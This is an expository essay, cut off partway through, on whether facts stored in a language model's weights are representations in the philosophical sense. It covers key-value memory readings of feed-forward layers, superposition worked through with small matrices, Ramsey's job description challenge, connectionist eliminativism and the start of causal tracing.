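# Whether facts stored in the weights of a neural network are represented there

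## How a trained network stores facts in its weights

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. When a user asks one where the Eiffel Tower is, it answers "Paris", although the question doesn't mention the city. The answer must come from training, which changes the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. Engineers therefore say that the weights store the fact. Philosophers of cognitive science also ask whether anything among the weights represents the fact, as a sentence in a guidebook does, or whether the weights merely cause the model to produce the right word. The philosopher William Ramsey argues that anyone who calls an inner state a representation must show how it functions as one, which he calls the job description challenge. Whether weights can meet that challenge depends partly on how they store facts, which involves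 fairly simple arithmetic.

### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of layers of connected units, or "neurons", and every connection has a weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes each unit as computing a weighted sum of its inputs, applying a simple function to the sum and passing on the result. That result is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit receives 2 and 1 over connections with weights 0.5 and −3. The sum is −2, and if the function replaces negative numbers with zero, as a common one does, the activation is 0. Different inputs can change the unit's activation while its weights stay the same.

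Training sets a network's weights, which start as random values. The network processes an example, then an algorithm compares the output with the desired one and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. For a language model, the desired output is the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text that people have written. The training text often runs to trillions of words. Sentences that mention the Eiffel Tower gradually shift the weights towards values that make "Paris" likely in the right places, without anyone entering the tower's location by hand. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

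The idea that knowledge is stored in the connections of a network is older than language models. In the 1980s, the psychologists and computer scientists known as connectionists proposed it as an account of human memory. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) modelled processing as the formation of patterns of activation over many simple units, which excite and inhibit one another through modifiable connections. According to the encyclopedia article *Parallel Distributed Processing Models of Memory*, such models are called connectionist because the knowledge that governs retrieval lies in the strengths of the connections. Connectionists held that information is stored "non-symbolically in the weights", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. The rival classical view was that a mind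 stores strings of symbols, much as a computer does.

Activations carry what a network is currently processing, while weights carry what it has kept. A model that can answer the same factual question today and next week must rely on its weights, because its activations don't last that long. But the connectionist claim, taken strictly, is about storage rather than representation, and saying that weights store a fact may mean only that they explain why the network can produce it.

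### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content, and the two are easy to confuse. On a paper road map, the vehicle is the printed lines, which may be creased or in two colours. The content is the road layout those lines represent, and it can be right or wrong. If a council closes a road, the map becomes inaccurate even though its ink hasn't changed.

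Interpretability research often blurs a representation's vehicle with its content, because it uses the word "feature" for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for interpretability researchers, collects examples. It quotes Chris Olah and colleagues (2020), who write that weights connect features to each other, which makes a feature an item inside the network, but also that a network has many neurons for recognising "dog related features, including heads", which makes a feature a property of dogs. Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for properties of the world, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for directions in a network's activation space. "The model has a feature for Paris" could therefore describe either a vehicle or a content, and someone who finds the vehicle may believe they have established the content.

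The post's list of candidate vehicles of representation includes activations, and regions or directions in the space of possible activations, and does not include weights. This emphasis is usual and understandable, since activations come and go with the things they might stand for. But weights are the obvious place to look for a fact that the model keeps between conversations.

### The feed-forward layer as a key-value memory

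Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer using two kinds of component. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun it refers to. The feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works on each token's vector separately. In the standard design, feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights.

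The most influential account of what they do comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A key-value memory is a store in which keys serve as addresses and values as the stored content; a query that matches a key brings back the value that belongs to it. Leaving out minor terms, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are two matrices of weights, and f is a function such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of K is a key. The layer first multiplies x with every key, number by number, and adds up the products, which gives a high score where x and the key point in similar directions. It then applies f, so that poor matches drop to zero. What remains is one coefficient for each key. Each key also has a partner, the corresponding row of V, and the layer scales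 every value by its coefficient and sums them. The model adds that sum to the vector it already had and passes the total to the next layer. Keys and values are weights and stay put. The coefficients are activations, and exist only while the model processes this input.

Others, including the designers of the transformer, had already noticed the likeness. Geva and colleagues examined what the memories contain. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, which had 4,096 keys in each layer, and retrieved the 25 training passages that triggered each sampled key most strongly. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly shallow in the lower layers, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", and more often topical in the upper layers, such as passages about television shows.

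The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In the lower ten layers it almost never did. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. A single memory usually did not determine a layer's top word. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least about 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word differed from that of every memory that contributed to it.

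These results support the claim that the layer works by matching and retrieving. They give much less support to the idea that it stores each fact in its own separate place. The patterns the annotators found were also patterns in text, such as "ends with a time range", rather than facts about landmarks. Later work extended the matching-and-retrieving interpretation to facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, in which the first matrix detects the bridge in the incoming vector, the function f filters out weak and accidental matches, and the second matrix adds several associated facts at once.

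Researchers still commonly read these layers as key-value memories. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), for example, adopts this reading as background and treats each neuron as one key with one value. The reading has needed some adjustment because many current models use three matrices in these layers rather than two. The extra matrix, the gate, amplifies or weakens each memory's coefficient. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested the reading on newer models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They compared a model's own keys and values with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations into simpler parts. One test measured whether individual memories or autoencoder features pick out properties such as the sentiment of a text. In the smaller Gemma model, the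 model's own memories scored 0.827 and the autoencoder 0.846. A transformer with random weights scored 0.798, so this test gives little evidence of how much of the interpretability comes from training.

*MemoryLLM* (2026) raises a different difficulty. A key has no fixed, readable query, because the vectors it responds to already mix everything that attention has gathered and can change a good deal with context.

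Researchers also disagree about where facts are stored. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, treats storage in feed-forward layers as one of two main hypotheses. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that, when layers were disabled in several model families, GPT and LLaMA models suffered most from the loss of early feed-forward layers, while Qwen models, and DeepSeek models built on them, also depended heavily on early attention layers. Another test in the paper conflicted with the Qwen result, since severing selected attention layers in a small Qwen model produced a drop of only 8.25 per cent, against 83.55 per cent for feed-forward layers, but the paper gives more weight to the first test. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) likewise found that attention in the first five or so layers of a larger Qwen model matters for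 factual recall. Models also seem to have more than one way to retrieve a fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports a second, different path through the layers in about four fifths of the cases examined, in both a LLaMA and a Qwen model.

The dispute over location has limited bearing on whether facts are represented in the weights, since attention layers consist of weights too. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that, in a one-layer transformer on an artificial recall task, either the attention layer or the MLP can hold the facts if it has enough weights. How many facts come to share the same weights matters more, as a very small example shows.

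### Two facts in one matrix

Let the Eiffel Tower have the key (0.6, 0.8) and the Brandenburg Gate the key (0.8, −0.6). Let Paris have the value (1, 1) and Berlin the value (1, −1). Real models use vectors with thousands of numbers, but the mechanism is the same with two. To store the pairing of a key with a value, multiply each number in the value by each number in the key. The result, called the outer product, is a square of four numbers. Do this for both facts and add the squares together:

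| Entry of the matrix | From tower and Paris | From gate and Berlin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Top right | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × (−0.6) = −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Bottom left | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | (−1) × 0.8 = −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Bottom right | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | (−1) × (−0.6) = 0.6 | 1.4 |

The store is now a matrix with the rows (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4). A query takes the dot product of each row with a key. For the Eiffel Tower, the first row gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1, so the output is (1, 1), which is Paris. For the Brandenburg Gate, the rows give 1.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 1 and −0.2 × 0.8 + 1.4 × (−0.6) = −1, so the output is (1, −1), which is Berlin.

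Both answers are exact because the keys have length 1 and are at right angles, so each key multiplied with itself gives 1 and with the other gives 0. No entry in the matrix belongs to the tower alone. Each of the four numbers is a sum with one part from each fact, and removing the Brandenburg Gate would change all four. Connectionists call this superposition. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises a 1991 account by the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who counted two items as superposed when the same resources represent both. Here those resources are the weights, though the term can also apply to patterns of activation. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called the opposite scheme, with one element for each thing, a local representation. They granted that it is easier to understand, because the structure of the network then mirrors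 the structure of the knowledge.

The little matrix is a feed-forward layer with the function f left out and K and V multiplied together. If K and V were kept separate, a layer with two neurons could give each fact its own row of K and its own row of V. So the key-value design allows facts to be stored separately, and networks use superposition to fit more facts into the same number of weights. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, point out that models which assign facts to individual neurons store too few facts for their size, whereas trained language models have been found to store about as many as their number of weights allows.

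When a network stores more facts than it can have keys at right angles to one another, the facts interfere. Suppose the example gains a third fact, with the key (−1, 0) for the Colosseum and the value (−1, 1) for Rome. The rows become (2.4, 0.2) and (−1.2, 1.4), and the tower's key now retrieves (1.6, 0.4), which is no city's vector. The model can still choose the city whose vector has the largest dot product with this output. The dot products are 2.0 for Paris, 1.2 for Berlin and −1.2 for Rome, so it chooses Paris, and the other two keys also lead to the right city. But Paris's lead over the runner-up has shrunk from 2 to 0.8. Garcia and colleagues call the interference cross-talk and the lead the margin, and count a fact as stored when its margin is above zero. Inside a transformer, attention delivers slightly noisy keys, so recall became reliable only once the margin was well above zero.

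A matrix can store far more facts if we allow some cross-talk. If all keys had to be at right angles, a square matrix with 1,000 rows could hold 1,000 facts. Nichani and colleagues proved that with randomly chosen vectors, the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of weights, up to logarithmic corrections, and that matrix has a million weights. These results concern what a network could store, and they assume vectors more regular than those of real models. Garcia and colleagues extend them to less regular vectors. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) links this to actual training by showing that any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, can be written as a function of its training examples. Each training step adds outer products to the layer's matrix, much as the table does, but each one pairs the input with a correction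 instead of a finished answer.

The arithmetic does not quite justify saying that the matrix contains two blended but intact facts. The same four numbers are also the sum of two other outer products, with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values (1.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 1.4), and those vectors stand for nothing in the story. Nothing in the matrix favours one split over the other. The split into tower and gate depends on knowing which vectors the rest of the network uses for which buildings. Garcia and colleagues' general theorem cannot by itself identify which facts a feed-forward layer holds either. It recasts the layer as a memory of stored examples, but it applies to any sufficiently varied set of examples.

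In the literature on storage, a "fact" is a pairing of one vector with another, and the matrix certainly stores two facts in that sense. In the ordinary sense, the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is about a tower and a city, and a store that had it wrong would be wrong about them. Researchers can change a model's weights so that it gives the tower's location as Rome, and most people would then call the model mistaken. Using "fact" in both senses can hide the question of whether anything in the matrix is about the Eiffel Tower or whether the matrix only turns one vector into another.

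## What an internal state must do to count as a representation

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) recalls asking, as a graduate student in the mid-1980s, how the nodes or connections of a neural network functioned as representations. People tended to shrug and reply, "what else could they be doing?" Ramsey answers that they could be acting as what he calls causal mediators. A causal mediator responds reliably to one event and brings about another, as a relay in a circuit does, without standing for anything. He argues that many of the states cognitive scientists describe as representations are only causal mediators.

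### Content and function

The job description challenge depends on separating two demands, which Facchin calls the demands for content and function in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*. A state meets the demand for content if it is about something, and a theory of content explains why it is about that thing and not another. It meets the demand for function if the system also uses it as a representation.

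The book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, uses a compass to distinguish what gives a representation its content from what makes it function as one. The needle's position gets its content from its dependence on magnetic north, but someone could understand that dependence perfectly without knowing how a compass works as a representation. It works as one because people consult the needle to find out about directions. The chapter argues that scientists can leave the theory of content until later but can't put off the question of function, just as a biologist can't justify calling an organ a pump if all it does is absorb a chemical, as a sponge would.

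The requirement that a state function as a representation is hard to meet inside a mechanism, because the representations we know best have readers. Driftwood that happens to form the shape of a route to a nearby lake represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. A theory of the mind can't put a reader inside the head, since the reader would need a mind of its own, which the theory would also have to explain. So the theory has to explain how something simpler than a mind could use a state in a way we would still recognise as representing.

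Philosophers usually argue that an internal state is a representation by showing that it works in much the same way as something everyone already counts as one, such as a map. If an animal steers by some structure in its brain as a driver steers by a map, there is good reason to call that structure a representation. The comparison can also count against a state. If a state works like a battery, one could say that it represents how much longer a process can run, but Facchin points out that this adds nothing and might lead researchers to look for encoded content when they should be asking how energy is stored. He also notes that working like a familiar representation is enough for a state to count as one, but may not be necessary.

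### The firing pin

Facchin uses the firing pin of a gun to show that responding reliably to something isn't enough to represent it. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin moves forward and strikes the cartridge, so the pin's position indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger. Gunmakers include the pin because this connection lets people control when the gun fires. But the pin just passes the effect of the pull to the cartridge, and doesn't represent the trigger. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, attributes the example to Ramsey's book.

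The firing pin is a more serious problem than an accidental correlation for the view that indicating something is enough to represent it. Sea level indicates the position of the moon, but nobody would say that the sea represents the moon. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a stricter account, on which a state represents something if the system has recruited it because it indicates that thing. This excludes the sea but not the firing pin. Pointing out that a part with a function can fail does not help much either. If a worn pin slips forward when nobody has touched the trigger, one could say that it has misrepresented the trigger as pulled, but a gunsmith could describe the failure fully by saying that the pin slipped.

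If guns contain representations, then the metal strip in a thermostat and the light-sensitive cell in a smoke detector are representations too, as is almost anything that responds reliably to its surroundings. Facchin calls this view panrepresentationalism and objects mainly that it leaves no real distinction between states that represent and states that don't. The view also adds nothing to an explanation. An engineer who knows how the strip bends with heat and switches off the furnace already understands the thermostat, and learns nothing more from being told that the strip represents the temperature.

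Ramsey thinks that much of cognitive science already uses "representation" so broadly that the word is empty. Suppose someone proposes a purely mechanical theory of some mental ability. The inner states it describes will respond to particular inputs, so on one popular usage they represent those inputs. On another, the system's whole architecture encodes what the system knows. A theory of the mind without representations then becomes almost impossible to conceive, and the claim that minds use representations can no longer be a discovery. In *Must cognition be representational?*, Ramsey (2017) adds that people encourage such empty notions when they define cognition as representational. This loose usage has spread to machine learning, where, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), researchers sometimes call any intermediate pattern of activation a representation.

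The psychologist Roitblat, whom Ramsey criticises, defined a representation loosely in 1982, as any internal change caused by experience. If training counts as experience, every weight that training has altered is a representation. The question about facts in weights would then have an immediate answer, but not a useful one, because the definition gives no reason to say that the altered weights represent the location of the Eiffel Tower rather than the spelling of "Eiffel" or nothing in particular.

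### Why weights are a harder case than activations

Writers on representation in neural networks mostly have activations in mind. *Use and usability* (2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists use the term "representation". It gives the activation of hidden units, those between a network's input and output, as a typical candidate. Weights stay fixed after training, as *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) notes, so they are the same whether the question is about the Eiffel Tower or bread.

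Weights could still count as representations despite this constancy, just as a guidebook gives the tower's location even while it sits on a shelf. But because weights are constant, we can't use one of the usual ways to find out what a state stands for, which is to see when it occurs.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) contrasts neural networks with symbolic systems, which look up rules in a database while they process an input. In a network, the weights determine how the processing goes. The two-fact matrix, for example, turned the tower's vector into the vector for Paris. When someone drives with a road map, the driver, not the map, turns a position into a movement of the steering wheel. On this comparison, the weights look more like the driver's habits than like the map. The contrast with symbolic systems is less sharp if feed-forward layers are key-value memories, because such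 a layer adds a scaled copy of a row of weights to the passing vector, which is at least a little like reading out a database entry.

Ward (2026) argues that a directive state, one that concerns what a system is to do, is a representation only if it can help to bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour. If weights are instructions rather than descriptions, a version of this condition would apply to them. A weight that always multiplies the same input by the same number doesn't obviously meet it, though a large group of weights might.

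Many facts also share the same weights, as the two facts in the small matrix did, whereas a road map usually has a separate line for each road. If no weight or pattern of weights is specific to the tower's location, it is unclear what could represent that location.

### Arguments that rely on activations

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models represent the world. They say their hypothesis concerns activations, not the "more permanent weights that encode the model's learned knowledge". They draw five conditions from the leading theories of representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from some process of selection.

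Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. But a probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations to change the probe's prediction for a square. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

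Neither step transfers directly to weights. A probe relates differences in activations to differences between boards, but the weights are the same for every board. To show that a model's weights carry information about the Eiffel Tower, researchers would have to compare them with the weights of models trained on different text, or with the same model's weights earlier in training. Researchers can edit weights, but a changed answer shows only that the weights helped cause the original one, not that they represented a fact. The edit would have to change answers to many questions in ways that fit the supposed content. For example, a model edited to place the tower in Rome would also have to give sensible directions to it from the Colosseum.

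Goldstein and Levinstein discuss weights mainly under the condition about selection. Training tends to retain arrangements of weights that reduce prediction errors, much as natural selection retains traits that help organisms survive. They conclude that an arrangement of weights has a function, which depends on how it helps reduce those errors. They acknowledge that mutations are random and training adjustments aren't, but think this makes no difference, since both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

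Even if they are right that the weights have a function, that is not enough to make them a representation, because a firing pin has a function and represents nothing. We also need an account of what uses the stored fact. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the general point that a representation's function depends on the downstream subsystems that consume, interpret and use it, as well as on its origin. For weights, one would have to find the part of the network that consumes and interprets them, and show that it uses them as a guide to where the tower is.

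Even if the activations leading to "Paris" represent the city, the weights that produced them don't necessarily represent the Eiffel Tower's location, because a cause doesn't have to share the content of what it produces. A printing press needs both its plate and its rollers to print a page stating that the tower is in Paris, but only the plate carries that sentence, in reverse. The content of the activations doesn't show whether the weights are more like the plate or the rollers.

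Another argument for representation in language models may count against representation in their weights. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's opponents think a language model is a vast look-up table, a list of input-output pairs encoded in its parameters. On that view, representations would be largely unnecessary.

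Yetman replies that look-up tables can't deal with inputs they don't contain, while language models often can. When Li and colleagues retrained Othello-GPT with a quarter of the possible games missing, 99.98 per cent of its moves in a test on the full range of games were still legal. This is good evidence against a look-up table for Othello, but much weaker evidence against one for the Eiffel Tower's location, because no general pattern would let a model work out which city the tower is in. The model must have learned that from text, and a look-up table remains a serious alternative for isolated facts like this.

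A model can answer the question in wordings that were not in its training data, so the table would have to match inputs approximately. Yetman considers this possibility. A table for translating English into French might group words by the pairs of letters they contain, and so put the unfamiliar "kitty" with "kitten" and return *chaton*. Yetman thinks such a system would use representations, because it compares inputs with stored patterns. If so, the keys in a feed-forward layer would seem to qualify. But a coin sorter also compares new coins with a stored pattern, the widths of its slots. It is hard to see why the sorter should count as representing coins, so the argument needs something more than matching.

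### Objections to the challenge

Ramsey says classical computational theories meet the challenge. They often explain how we solve a problem by proposing that the brain builds a model of the situation, and that symbols in the model help solve the problem by standing in for parts of the situation. This is his answer to the worry that no theory could meet the challenge, since he could object that a theory that reduces representation to physical causes no longer describes representation, and that any other theory leaves it unexplained.

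Critics have made two objections to this answer. The first is that some of the roles Ramsey accepts seem to presuppose a thinking agent who uses the representations, and if so, classical theories fail the challenge too. Ramsey replies that the user need not be a complete mind. He cites Daniel Dennett's proposal that one can explain an intelligent inner reader by breaking it down into simpler and simpler components, though someone still has to carry out that explanation for each system. The second objection is that if classical models qualify because they mirror the structure of a situation, neural networks can mirror structure too. Critics who make this objection accept the challenge as fair and dispute only Ramsey's verdict on networks, so a defender of representation in weights could welcome it.

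Sprevak objects that Ramsey is too quick to deny that receptors are representations. Scientists explain how an animal copes with its surroundings partly by supposing that the activity of a brain cell that responds to edges belongs to a wider inner model, in which it stands in for an edge. That role could make the activity a representation, even though the cell may look like a mere relay when considered alone. This seems right, but it requires evidence that the activity has the wider role. For weights, that means examining what the rest of the network does with a layer's output.

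A more basic objection is that scientists may define their terms as they like, so a technical notion of representation needn't resemble the everyday one. *Demands on a representational theory* replies by imagining a "representational" theory of disease in which the representations are viruses and bacteria. The theory might explain illness very well, but the explanation would come entirely from the notion of infection. People who call a state a representation also expect it to have certain features, such as that it could be wrong, and a new definition doesn't justify those expectations.

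The everyday notion is imprecise, and Ramsey concedes that applying it takes judgement. This is a weakness, since reasonable people may disagree about whether a thermostat represents anything. Strict definitions have problems too. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that one thing designates another, relative to some process, if the process takes the first as input and its behaviour then depends on the second. Ramsey points out that his digestion takes in beer and then behaves in a way that depends on what he has already eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer seems to designate that food.

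### Four tests for weights

The two demands lead to four tests for a fact stored in weights: an identifiable vehicle, determinate content, a role that the content helps explain, and the possibility of error. Not everyone accepts all four, and passing one does not guarantee passing the others.

An identifiable vehicle would be a group of weights, or a pattern across them, that carries a particular fact rather than everything the model has learned. People disagree about what kind of thing to look for. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) remarks that concepts supposedly reside in weights, units or layers, "depending on the model architecture and who you ask". The need for an identifiable vehicle matters especially for weights because Ramsey does not count a system's general know-how as representation when no separate structures correspond to separate items.

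A representation must also have determinate content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* gives the example of a state that normally occurs when a dog is present but also occurs when there is a horse in poor light. Something must make that state represent dogs rather than dogs or badly lit horses. For weights, the most important question is whether they represent that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or that the word "Paris" tends to follow certain other words. Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent the world or only text. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's activations can be about cats because cats cause people to write about cats, and the model learns from the writing. A similar causal chain connects the tower to the weights, but it passes through the text, so the chain alone doesn't determine whether the weights are about the tower or the text.

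Sprevak takes Ramsey to require that a state's content be relevant either to how the system works or to our best explanation of how it works. We can always describe a network purely as arithmetic, just as we can describe an animal purely as chemistry, so nobody could show that we have to mention content. The test is whether content explains something that the arithmetic leaves obscure. For instance, it might provide a single explanation of why a model gives the right city, country and river when asked about the tower in dozens of different ways. If each answer depended on a separate association, there would be much less for the content to explain.

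The possibility of error is the most disputed of the four. Harding, another philosopher who has written on language models, holds that a representation must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent. Yetman rejects this requirement with the example of a map of Toronto that gets the highways right and everything else wrong. A driver who keeps to the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. The example shows that error needn't lead to failure, but it doesn't show that a representation can be incapable of error, because the map is still wrong about the side streets.

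For weights to pass the test, the error must lie in the weights themselves and not only in the model's output. A model trained on false guidebooks might answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The false answer alone doesn't show that the weights are wrong about the tower, just as a typewriter's faulty key can print misspelt words without being wrong about spelling.

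## Whether a single fact can be picked out among the weights

When the same weights hold many facts, it doesn't seem possible to correct one fact and leave the rest alone. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory stores information as some neural networks do, then people have no beliefs. One of their premises is that no distinct part of such a network represents any particular proposition. If the same is true of language models, no distinct set of weights represents the Eiffel Tower's location.

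### The argument against beliefs

People explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires, a practice that philosophers call folk psychology. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory that could turn out to be false. They think that, according to this theory, beliefs are functionally discrete, meaningful and causally active, and they call these claims together propositional modularity.

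Beliefs are functionally discrete if someone can gain or lose one while keeping the others. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, but remember everything else. Beliefs are also meaningful, and their effects depend on what they mean. Someone who believes that mountain snow delays the train will typically expect a delay after learning that there is snow in the mountains. Finally, beliefs are causally active, with different beliefs active on different occasions. Suppose a butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which one he used.

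In a semantic network, an older model of memory that links concepts in a diagram, each proposition has its own node, and a programmer can delete one node without touching the rest. Ramsey and colleagues contrast this with networks that spread each piece of information over many weights and in which no hidden unit stands for anything in particular. They add that such a network must be meant as a theory of cognition itself, because if it only described the hardware that runs a more conventional memory, beliefs could still exist at the higher level.

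The argument still has to show that if these states are missing, beliefs are missing too. Scientists who replace a theory sometimes keep the things it described. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, but not that they didn't exist. Scientists did abandon caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, because nothing in the new theory of heat was much like it. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would be abandoned as caloric was, though they admit this is a judgement call. They also leave open whether the networks they describe are good models of people.

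Only the claim about missing states matters for facts in a language model. A model could represent the tower's location without resembling human memory, and it makes no difference whether folk psychology is a theory.

### Network A and Network B

To illustrate the claim, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, to classify sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight inputs encoded the animal and the other eight encoded the property attributed to it, so "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. Ten propositions were true, such as "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have fins". Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false,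 neither of which was in its training set.

If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, Network A has 68 weights, and each judgement draws on many of them. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that each weight helps to encode many propositions. They wrote that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a part in a judgement.

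Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", and none corresponded to the new proposition, whereas in a semantic network the addition would appear as one extra node. Networks trained on a few more or a few fewer propositions would also differ, although all of them would store the information that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues inferred that these networks share nothing describable in connectionist terms that could be the belief that dogs have fur.

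A widespread difference in weights between two separately trained networks doesn't show that the extra proposition required widespread changes. Networks that start from different random weights usually finish with different weights, even if they learn exactly the same propositions. A better test would be to take the trained Network A and look for a small change to its weights that adds "Fish have eggs" and leaves the other sixteen judgements intact.

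Ramsey and colleagues anticipated something like this. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, where a casual inspection would miss it, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence alone. They conceded that a network might encode its propositions in a similar way, and that finding such an encoding would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought critics had to show that this was likely, not just possible.

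Ramsey and colleagues also rejected two other candidates for the belief that dogs have fur. The first was the pattern of activation that the proposition produces in the hidden units. That pattern lasts only as long as its input, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The second was the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern. This disposition lasts, but they argued that the network's dispositions are inseparable, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

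### Distribution and superposition

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a network as a counterexample to the assumption that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though that representation is distributed. A defender of the original argument can reply that the features of this network that act separately aren't truly distributed.

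This dispute conflates distribution with superposition. A fact is distributed if storing it takes many weights, whether or not those weights also store anything else. Suppose the two-fact matrix held only the fact about the Eiffel Tower. Both rows would be (0.6, 0.8), so the fact would occupy all four weights, but setting them to zero would remove it. Distribution alone is therefore no problem for an explanation that mentions one stored fact. Any problem comes from superposition, which here means adding the Brandenburg Gate's numbers to the same four weights.

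We can still ask whether the gate's fact helped to produce an answer about the tower. The gate's part of the top row is 0.8 and −0.6. For the tower's key, that part contributes 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8, which is 0, and the gate's part of the bottom row also contributes 0. Removing the gate's fact would change every weight but leave the answer "Paris" unchanged. In this matrix, then, the stored fact about the tower explains the answer without the fact about the gate.

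Cross-talk from the Colosseum fact adds (0.6, −0.6) to the output for the tower's key, which makes the case less clear-cut. When keys overlap, a stored fact's contribution to an answer is a matter of degree. Asking how much a fact contributed still makes sense, though the answer is less tidy than a choice between Clouseau's two beliefs.

The dispute is over whether the information about the gate affects the answer. It doesn't, because the gate's numbers cancel out, although an opponent could rightly point out that they still take part in the calculation. A more serious worry is that the calculation assumes the split into a tower part and a gate part, which depends on knowing the keys. In a real model, researchers would have to find the keys.

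Egan objects to a different step. Even if connectionist theory has no name for whatever stores a particular belief, it doesn't follow that the belief does nothing, because a unit in one science may look arbitrary in a more basic one. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and they can be right even if the gene's complicated structure has no special significance for biochemistry. Likewise, a belief could be a single unit in psychology even if network theory describes it as scattered.

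This is a good reply on behalf of beliefs, but it helps less with the claim that weights represent the tower's location. Geneticists have evidence that the gene acts as a unit, and the claim about weights needs similar evidence that the fact does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics also object that networks like A and B are too weak to explain basic abilities such as short-term memory. That counts against them as models of people but doesn't tell us whether their weights hold separable facts. The most direct evidence would come from changing one fact in a trained model and seeing what else changed.

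### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find single facts in language models and then change them. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle".

Their method for finding facts, causal tracing, runs the model on an unfinished sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" under three conditions:

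1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" as soon as these enter the network, which usually spoils the answer.
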